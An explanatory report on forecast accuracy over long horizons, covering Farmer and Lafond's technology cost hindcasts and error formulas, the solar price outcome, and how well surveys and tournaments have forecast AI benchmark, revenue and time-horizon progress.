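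These results cover short lead times. All the questions in Metaculus's spring round concerned events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after the system submits its forecasts. Neither result can show whether AI systems have skill at forecasting five or ten years ahead.

AI systems' strengths may only partly carry over to long-range forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks their main advantage is how quickly they can gather evidence and check historical frequencies. He estimates that a system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Fresh information like this is valuable for forecasting the next month but of little use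 for forecasting the next decade. Historical frequencies stay useful for longer, if the future resembles the past.

A ten-year test of today's systems, started now, would finish at the end of 2036. Asking them the same questions at lead times of one, two and five years would give, well before then, a first estimate of how quickly their accuracy declines.

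## Do fast-moving technologies have shorter horizons?

Technologies improve at very different speeds, so records of their costs can show whether rapid change makes forecasting harder. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used hindcasts to test trend forecasts for 53 technologies up to 20 years ahead. US milk became about 2% cheaper each year, solar panels about 10% and transistors about 40%. Their results imply that cost forecasts become wrong by a factor of two much sooner for fast technologies than for slow ones. But forecasts of when a technology will reach a given cost are typically off by no more years for fast technologies than for slow ones.

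### A trend with random shocks

Farmer and Lafond start from a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year. They work with the logarithm of the cost, which turns a constant percentage fall into a constant step. Each year's step is the technology's average step, called the drift, plus an unpredictable shock. The typical size of the shocks is the volatility, K. The logarithm therefore follows the random walk described earlier, with a trend added.

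Farmer and Lafond forecast a technology's cost by starting from the latest cost and assuming that the average yearly change of the last m years will continue. A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways.

Future shocks accumulate. Each has a variance of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute K²τ.

The forecaster's estimate of the drift also has some error, because an average of m noisy years has a variance of K²/m. Projecting the trend τ years ahead multiplies this error by τ and its variance by τ², which adds K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast error.

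The first error comes from future shocks and the second from past ones, so they are independent and their variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

More data can shrink the second term, which comes from misjudging the trend, but not the first, which comes from future shocks. The two terms are equal when the lead time is as long as the record. With 15 years of data, the misjudged trend accounts for 40% of the error variance of a ten-year forecast and two-thirds of the error variance of a thirty-year one.

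The formula assumes the volatility is known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same m years. When Farmer and Lafond measure errors relative to the estimated volatility, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 for five years of changes and about 1.17 for fifteen.

### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost records, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. Many of these records cover only 15 or 20 years. To get as many tests as possible, they used just six years of costs for each forecast, which gives five yearly changes. Starting from every possible year, they made 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so they could pool errors from technologies as different as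 milk and transistors.

The errors grew with lead time at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. In their revised model, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year, and the error variance becomes

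K² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

This reduces to the original formula when θ = 0. With θ = 0.63, it matched the observed errors at nearly every lead time, though its estimates were slightly too low for the first two years. It also predicted well how often errors of different sizes occurred. For a ten-year forecast from 15 years of data, the correction makes the predicted typical error about a third larger.

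The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit these same errors. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records, the average was about 0.25, and a model with that value predicted errors that were too small. They point out that such short records give poor estimates of θ. The higher value may also partly make up for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the trend.

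The 6,391 forecasts also provide far fewer independent tests, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities. Causes that affect several industries at once are harder to account for. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972.

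Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this well.

Several records contain structural breaks, where the trend clearly changed. Farmer and Lafond neither modelled nor removed these breaks, so the observed errors include their effect. They concluded that breaks were not "so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". Their conclusion applies to the average technology in the sample, and a forecaster whose technology has a large break will do much worse.

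Forecast errors fell as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as they should if the trend is constant. If rates of improvement changed often, adding older data would eventually make forecasts worse. By the simple formula, using 16 changes instead of 5 cuts the typical error of a twenty-year forecast by a third. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test wider windows.

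### Faster progress, larger shocks

Farmer and Lafond also compared each technology's volatility with its speed. A straight line fitted the data well:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate of improvement

The rate of improvement accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that technology investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

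The finding supports the sceptic in one respect, since costs that fall faster also fall more erratically. But the shocks grow more slowly than the progress. Along the line, the typical shock falls from 1.16 times a year's progress for a technology that improves by 5% a year to 0.8 times for one that improves by 50%.

The fast end of the line depends on only five of the 53 technologies, those that improved by more than 12% a year: transistors, DRAM memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Their volatility varies widely. It was 0.24 for transistors, where the line predicts 0.40, and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, where the line predicts 0.66.

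### A slow and a fast technology compared

The table combines the fitted line with the error formula to show how much speed matters. Farmer and Lafond did not publish these figures, which are calculated here from their equations. Each technology has 15 years of data, and an error of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, corresponds to a factor of two. The rates are also in natural logarithms, so a rate of 50% means the cost falls by 39% a year.

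| Rate of improvement | Volatility | Years until typical error reaches a factor of two (θ = 0) | The same with θ = 0.63 | Typical error ten years ahead, as a factor (θ = 0) | Typical error ten years ahead, in years of progress (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.058 | 39 | 28 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 0.096 | 21 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 0.172 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.400 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

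The slowest technology has a horizon about 15 times as long as the fastest. Horizons above 20 years are less certain because they exceed the lead times that Farmer and Lafond tested.

Most of the difference disappears when the horizon is measured in progress instead of years. If each halving of cost counts as one doubling of progress, the slow technology goes through 2.8 doublings before its typical error reaches a factor of two, and the fast one goes through 1.8. The fast technology's horizon is still somewhat shorter because it makes the same progress in fewer years, so its yearly shocks have less chance to cancel out.

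Forecasts are more accurate for the fast technology when error is measured in years. A ten-year forecast is typically off by 4.7 years of progress for the slow technology and 3.3 years for the fast one. With θ = 0.63, the errors are 6.3 and 4.4 years. If speed itself made technologies unpredictable, forecasts for the fast one should have had larger errors.

The size of the gap depends on which fit is used. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve on logarithmic scales, which gives a lower volatility of 0.31 at a rate of 50%. The fast technology's horizon is then 4.0 years, or 2.9 doublings, almost as many doublings as the slow one's. Horizons differ even more between individual technologies. With 15 years of data and each technology's own drift and volatility, the horizon would be about six years for transistors and less than one year for DNA sequencing. A planner therefore can't infer much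 about a technology's horizon just from the fact that it is moving fast.

A longer cost record would extend the slow technology's horizon far more than the fast one's. If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, the slow technology's horizon would rise from 39 years to about 143, while the fast one's would rise only from 2.6 years to 3.0. For the fast technology, nearly all the forecast error over that time comes from shocks that have not yet happened. Someone with other information, such as advance knowledge of a new manufacturing process, might foresee some of these shocks.

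A no-change baseline gives no horizon for a quantity with a steady trend, because the trend forecast's skill against that baseline grows with lead time. For the slow technology, expected skill rises from 39% one year ahead to 80% ten years ahead. For the fast one, it rises from 58% to 90%, even though the ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of five.

### How the solar forecast turned out

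Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels up to 2030. They started from the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt of capacity and used 33 yearly price changes, which gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The forecast range was wide because prices had varied a lot around their trend in the early 2000s. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

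For 2025, their equation gives a median price of about 25 cents in 2013 dollars. It gives a 68% chance of a price between 11 and 56 cents, and a 95% chance of one between 5 cents and $1.23.

The median forecast was about 3.7 times the actual price. The smarter E Europe's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaic (ITRPV) 2026 Launch* (2026) gives the average selling price of panels shipped in 2025 as "$9.00 per watt peak", evidently a mistake for 9 cents. pv magazine's *Global solar module prices largely stabilize with upward momentum* (2025) put the price in Europe at about 10 cents in early 2025. General US prices rose by a little over a third between 2013 and 2025, so 9 cents is roughly 6.6 cents in 2013 dollars.

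The error exceeds the factor-of-two tolerance, but the actual price is within the 95% range. The model gave about a 5% chance of a price this low or lower. At the forecast rate of decline, the price would not have reached 6.6 cents until about 2038, 13 years later than it did.

Other prices make the forecast look better. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports average prices in Europe of 15 cents for high-efficiency panels and 27 cents for bifacial ones, which collect light on both sides. Buyers of panels for smaller US projects paid 25 to 28 cents in the first half of the year, according to PV Tech's *Average distributed solar module price hits US$0.27/W in the US*. In 2013 dollars, these prices are about 11, 20 and 18 to 21 cents, all below the forecast's median but within its 68% range. The global average is probably the fairest comparison,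 because Farmer and Lafond took their solar prices from firms that research the whole market.

Part of the fall in prices may also have been temporary. Dardour and colleagues describe a glut in which Chinese manufacturers often sold panels close to or below the cost of making them. In the first quarter of 2026, prices in Europe rose by 5% to 14%. An increase of that size would remove only a small part of a 3.7-fold error.

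One outcome is not enough to tell whether the model's ranges are reliable. If they are reliable, a miss at least this large, in either direction, should occur about one time in nine.

### Trend models against experts

Forecasters can also relate cost to production instead of time. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the number of units ever made doubles. For solar panels, the industry's latest estimate is 26%, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law and that the two usually erred in the same direction.

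In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues tested both kinds of model against expert judgement. They compared actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies with forecasts made in various earlier years, none more than ten years before. According to CMCC's summary of the results, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. The actual cost also fell within the models' 5% to 95% ranges much more often than within the experts'.

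One reason may be that the experts were overconfident. Meng and colleagues found that the experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models'. They did not conclude that models are always better, because six technologies are a small sample and some of the experts' ranges did contain the actual cost.

Both methods produced forecasts that were too pessimistic for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, the errors shared a cause, and the six results provide much less evidence than six unrelated ones would. The simple error formula also understates the risk of forecasting several related technologies at once, because it doesn't account for the possibility that the forecasts will all be wrong together.

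The detailed models that inform climate policy were even less accurate. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and every one was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projection implied a 23% fall, but costs fell by about 80%, so the projected cost for 2020 was almost four times too high.

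The comparison is slightly unfair, because the modellers offered these figures as projections, not forecasts. But Way and colleagues point out that a forecast published in 2010, using a simple version of Wright's law, came far closer to the actual cost in 2020. They suspect that the projections failed partly because modellers limited how fast companies could build solar plants and assumed minimum costs for the plants. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

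Social pressure may also make forecasts too pessimistic. One researcher told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that fast. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for fast-improving technologies such as solar panels and batteries.

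Way and colleagues conclude that costs of this kind are predictable "even if the specific technological innovations that lead to lower costs are not". Solar panels are a real example of the gap in Popper's argument described earlier.

However, Way and colleagues' test of Wright's law on solar, wind and batteries gave the model an advantage. Forecasts with this law require a figure for future production, and they used the actual later figures. Like testing climate projections with actual greenhouse gas levels, this checks the relationship between two quantities, but not whether anyone could have predicted both. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts needed no information from after the forecast date.

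Experts can still be useful for technologies too new to have a cost record, because they seem to judge a technology's traits better than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised, then use the record of technologies with similar traits to estimate how fast costs will fall. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

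### Survivors, prices and steady trends

The 53 technologies are not a fair sample of the technologies someone might have wanted to forecast. Products that fail early rarely leave a long cost record, and Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies stay roughly flat after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 records because those 13 showed no clear improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year.

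Farmer and Lafond made that selection using each complete record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for ten years and then became more expensive for ten could therefore drop out of the sample, along with the large forecast errors it would have produced. They repeated the test with random halves of the 53 technologies and got similar results. The results therefore don't depend on a few unusual cases, but every technology in those halves had passed the same selection. The true errors for a newly promising technology are probably larger than the formula gives, by an unknown amount.

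For new technologies, the choice of model adds uncertainty. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to produce hydrogen, found that several reasonable models gave materially different cost projections even when they assumed the same rate of learning. The error formula omits this uncertainty because it assumes a particular form for the trend.

The data also measure only costs, so they miss improvements in what the technologies can do. The price of a television set, for example, doesn't capture how much its quality improved. Farmer and Lafond expect that better units would make their forecasts more accurate. For AI, their results apply most directly to quantities such as the price of computation. They offer less guidance on abilities, which have no natural unit like the watt. Using the fitted line for a measure that quadruples every year would also mean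 extrapolating well beyond the data. Such a measure has a rate of 139% a year on the logarithmic scale, compared with 84% for DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample.

Finally, the formula assumes that the drift stays constant, which might not be true of AI if it speeds up its own development. The test with longer windows supports the assumption for records of up to about 16 years. Farmer and Lafond cite studies showing that progress in computers has accelerated over longer periods, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation for 50 years at most.

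A change in drift matters more when it is large relative to the error the forecaster should already expect. Suppose the rate of the fast technology in the table rises from 50% to 60% just after someone makes a ten-year forecast. The change makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 2.7, which is well within the typical error of a factor of 5.1. If the rate doubles to 100%, the forecast is wrong by a factor of about 150, and the outcome is more than three standard deviations from the median.

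## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been so far?

Nearly all scored AI forecasts covered three years or less. In these forecasts, forecasters usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, but overestimated it on some other measures. If the benchmark errors stay in the same direction, forecasters can learn to correct for them, so those errors would be poor evidence of a limit on what anyone can know.

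### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 responded. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress. The research group Epoch AI later analysed the results. The last column of the table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, compares the improvement respondents expected with the actual improvement.

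| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Expected improvement as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
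| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

All five median forecasts were closer to the outcome than an assumption of no change, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect largely because of the survey's timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward gave much higher forecasts, and the release accounts for far more of that increase than a few weeks' difference in lead time could.

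Some respondents ignored the existing trend in Cybench scores and based their forecasts only on the test's difficulty. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later.

The revenue forecasts were less accurate. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The combined total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The same expected growth from the correct figure would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure and the underestimated growth each made the forecast too low by a factor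 of about 1.4.

The combined error was a factor of 1.9, just within a tolerance of a factor of two. Revenue grew almost fivefold during the year, so the error is equivalent to only about five months of growth.

Other errors were in the opposite direction. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risk from its own models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

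The annual State of AI Report ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade the following year. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The writers mostly chose unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, so getting 48% fully right is better than it looks. But they graded themselves, and because they gave no probabilities, nobody can check their calibration or calculate their skill.

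Many of their misses were events they expected too soon. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. In an analysis of the predictions from 2018 to 2024, they scored 75% on the industry's products and behaviour and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, counting partly right predictions as half. The investment and geopolitics scores are each based on four predictions.

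In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited readers to record their expectations, arguing that people who were confident about AI's future would have been just as confident five years earlier. Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow, which they can correct by widening them, but correcting a median that is too low requires shifting the whole forecast upward.

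### One to two years ahead

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in August 2025. His article *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his and other people's forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. The table combines some of his results with the institute's.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
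|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Task time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
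| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's. He also forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and models came within three points of that more than three years early.

The programming result came even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected scores on LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The score is therefore an imprecise measure of its ability, since a model that could solve anywhere from about 15% to 58% of such problems might plausibly get five right. Even the low end of that range is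 above the 14% experts expected for the end of 2026.

The panel's forecasts of task time horizons also imply a sudden slowdown. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told panellists that the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. On that forecast, the horizon doubles about every seven months through the end of 2026, but only every two and a half to three years after that. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours sooner, by 2028.

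Todd did better on this measure. He forecast 6 hours for the end of 2026, and in October he considered that on track. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

A few people expected progress to be faster than it was. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. The best-documented case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of AI development with many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities it forecast had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%,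 a development forecast for 12 months after publication would take 16 months.

The estimate depends on how the results are averaged. In the February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo got about 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than in the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up its own development about five months ahead of the scenario.

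Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 for the scenario because they thought it was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median estimates were later. They should therefore have expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Actual progress on most of these measures fell between the panel's medians and the scenario. Informed people foresaw roughly what happened, but the typical forecast was well below it.

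### Three years ahead

Among forecasts with stated probabilities, the longest lead times come from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on extinction risks. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, made their forecasts between June and October 2022, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI results that models later achieved.

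| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

How badly this reflects on the forecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen. If one cause drove them all, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43, the probability of the least likely outcome. For the experts, the two figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The same models improved on all four tests, so the true chances are probably much closer to 1 in 43 and 1 in 12.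 That is still a poor result for the superforecasters, but the experts' result could plausibly be bad luck.

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

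Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual participants did not beat a baseline that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than individuals, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline, but not that it beat the trend baseline. These comparisons cover climate and weapons as well as AI. The institute notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules forecast well.

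Some longer-range forecasts were more accurate. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall view of the pace "just right". In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper also found the researchers reasonably well calibrated, though progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language. Forecasts from a second survey, in mid-2022, were less accurate. Researchers expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, but it could do so within months.

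Researchers therefore did better on questions six years ahead than on those that resolved within a year. This doesn't show that distant forecasts are easier, because the two surveys covered different periods and the second came just before an unusually large jump in AI ability.

### Bias or noise?

The average error of a set of forecasts is called bias, and the variance of the errors around that average is called noise. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the noise. A forecaster who knows the bias can subtract it, but needs better information to remove the noise.

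The table compares benchmark forecasts by the ratio of correct to wrong answers, because errors in percentage points can't be averaged meaningfully. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles that ratio, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, but a rise from 10% to 12% increases it far less. The table includes seven median forecasts made about a year ahead. Two come from a 2021 contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran with superforecasters, as Cotra and Piper describe.

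| Benchmark and target date | Median forecast | Actual | Actual ratio divided by forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | 1.6 |
| MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), end of 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | At least 3.0 |

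On average, the forecast ratio was too low by a factor of about 1.9. This bias accounts for 44% of the mean squared error, measured in logarithms, and the rest was noise. Removing the bias would have reduced the typical error by about a quarter.

That calculation uses hindsight, since it estimates the bias from the same forecasts it corrects. A forecaster who had estimated the bias from the 2021 contest alone would have multiplied later ratios by about 3.3. This would have raised the end-of-2025 forecasts from 40% to 69% for FrontierMath and from 88% to 96% for SWE-bench Verified. The mean squared error on the four 2025 percentage scores would have almost tripled. The bias has varied in size, though its direction has been fairly steady.

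One reason may be that some forecasters had already corrected it. In 2021, Steinhardt expected even slower progress than the superforecasters did. When he forecast the same two benchmarks a year later, the actual scores fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

Bias also varies with the kind of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions and found no bias overall. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so raising every AI forecast by the same proportion would have made many of them worse. Some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. Those on computing power, for example, concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

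Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. One was misreading the percentage scale, as described above. The other was often forecasting a point halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because he could not tell whether the faster trend would last.

FrontierMath shows how much these two mistakes could matter. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 projected the ratio of correct to wrong answers instead of the percentage. Measuring 2025's growth from o3's 24% gives a forecast of about 60% for the end of 2026, while measuring it from the 2% just before o3 gives about 95%, very close to what happened. Using the right scale helps in both cases, but the forecast still depends on whether o3's jump counts as part of the trend, which nobody could be sure of in advance.

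A forecaster can also have good reason to average two trends and still make a long series of errors in one direction. Suppose a quantity used to double every seven months but has recently doubled every four. Over 16 months, the old trend multiplies it by 4.9 and the new one by 16. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely might predict the geometric mean, 8.8, which is too low by a factor of 1.8 if the new trend continues and too high by the same factor if the old one returns. If every AI benchmark follows the same trend, the forecaster will be wrong in the same direction on all of them, and a single uncertain judgement will look like bias across dozens of questions.

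If forecasters have a real bias, their errors should recur in later periods. They underestimated progress on benchmarks in 2021, in the 2022 tournament and in the 2025–26 LEAP surveys, though results in the AI Digest survey were more mixed. This pattern suggests a real bias, but it covers few periods, and a field that sped up more than once could surprise even well-calibrated forecasters several times.

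Cotra's experience supports the second possibility. She came third of 421 in the AI Digest survey, and she knew about the faster trend. In January 2026, when the longest task time horizon at 50% success was about 5 hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. The older trend implied slightly under 20 hours, so she deliberately went higher. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called the forecast "much too conservative" and guessed more than 100 hours.

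Cotra changed her mind largely because of one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above the previous record, so the measurement alone did not show that the trend had sped up. Cotra also pointed to agents that had completed some well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser.

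In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) made a smaller revision in April, shortening their estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Starting from the earlier model's 5 hours, the new rates give 37 to 48 hours at the end of 2026, near the top of Cotra's original range. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they give 63 to 78 hours, which is still below 100. Cotra's first forecast may well have been too low, but her second could be too high, and forecasters can easily overcorrect after a surprise.

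### Is AI an anomaly for forecasters?

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He also reports that some experts see nothing that needs explaining.

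The tournament results give some support to Alexander's view. Superforecasters do well on geopolitics partly by assuming that most things change slowly. They were much less accurate than the experts on the four AI outcomes, even though the two groups were equally accurate overall. Shared bad luck doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the same events surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more.

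Sceptics can reply that AI forecasters have made mistakes that are also common in other fields. Energy modellers, for example, badly underestimated how fast solar power would become cheaper. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million resolved questions were generally well calibrated, but consistently too high or too low in some important areas. Because AI outcomes are so closely linked, twenty failed forecasts may reflect only two or three separate surprises.

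The word "anomaly" describes benchmark forecasts better than AI forecasts in general. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and those who follow the field most closely have often done reasonably well a year ahead. Trend-based forecasting has not clearly failed. In the 2022 tournament, simple extrapolation was at least as accurate as the group median across all subjects.

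Many of the forecasts on Todd's and Alexander's side of the argument also share a selection effect. By December 2026, a forecast for 2030 may already have proved too low, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. The experts' forecast of 33% for LiveCodeBench Pro already counts as an error, while an equally large overestimate could not yet be counted. Similarly, both groups in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million, and companies have since spent more than $1 billion on one. Early lists of failed long-range forecasts will therefore contain mostly underestimates, even if forecasters are unbiased. Forecasts that have reached their target dates, such as those for the end of 2025, are a fairer sample.

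### Why there is no decay curve yet

Prieto's study of the Metaculus tournament comes closest to measuring how the accuracy of AI forecasts declines with lead time. The questions had lead times from six months to more than six years, though the longest-range questions had not yet resolved. He found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead, even after accounting for question category.

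These AI forecasts were poor to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions across Metaculus. A forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero, and about 70% of the AI forecasts beat that baseline. A Metaculus employee replied that the 70% figure can mislead, because even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would beat the baseline only two times in three.

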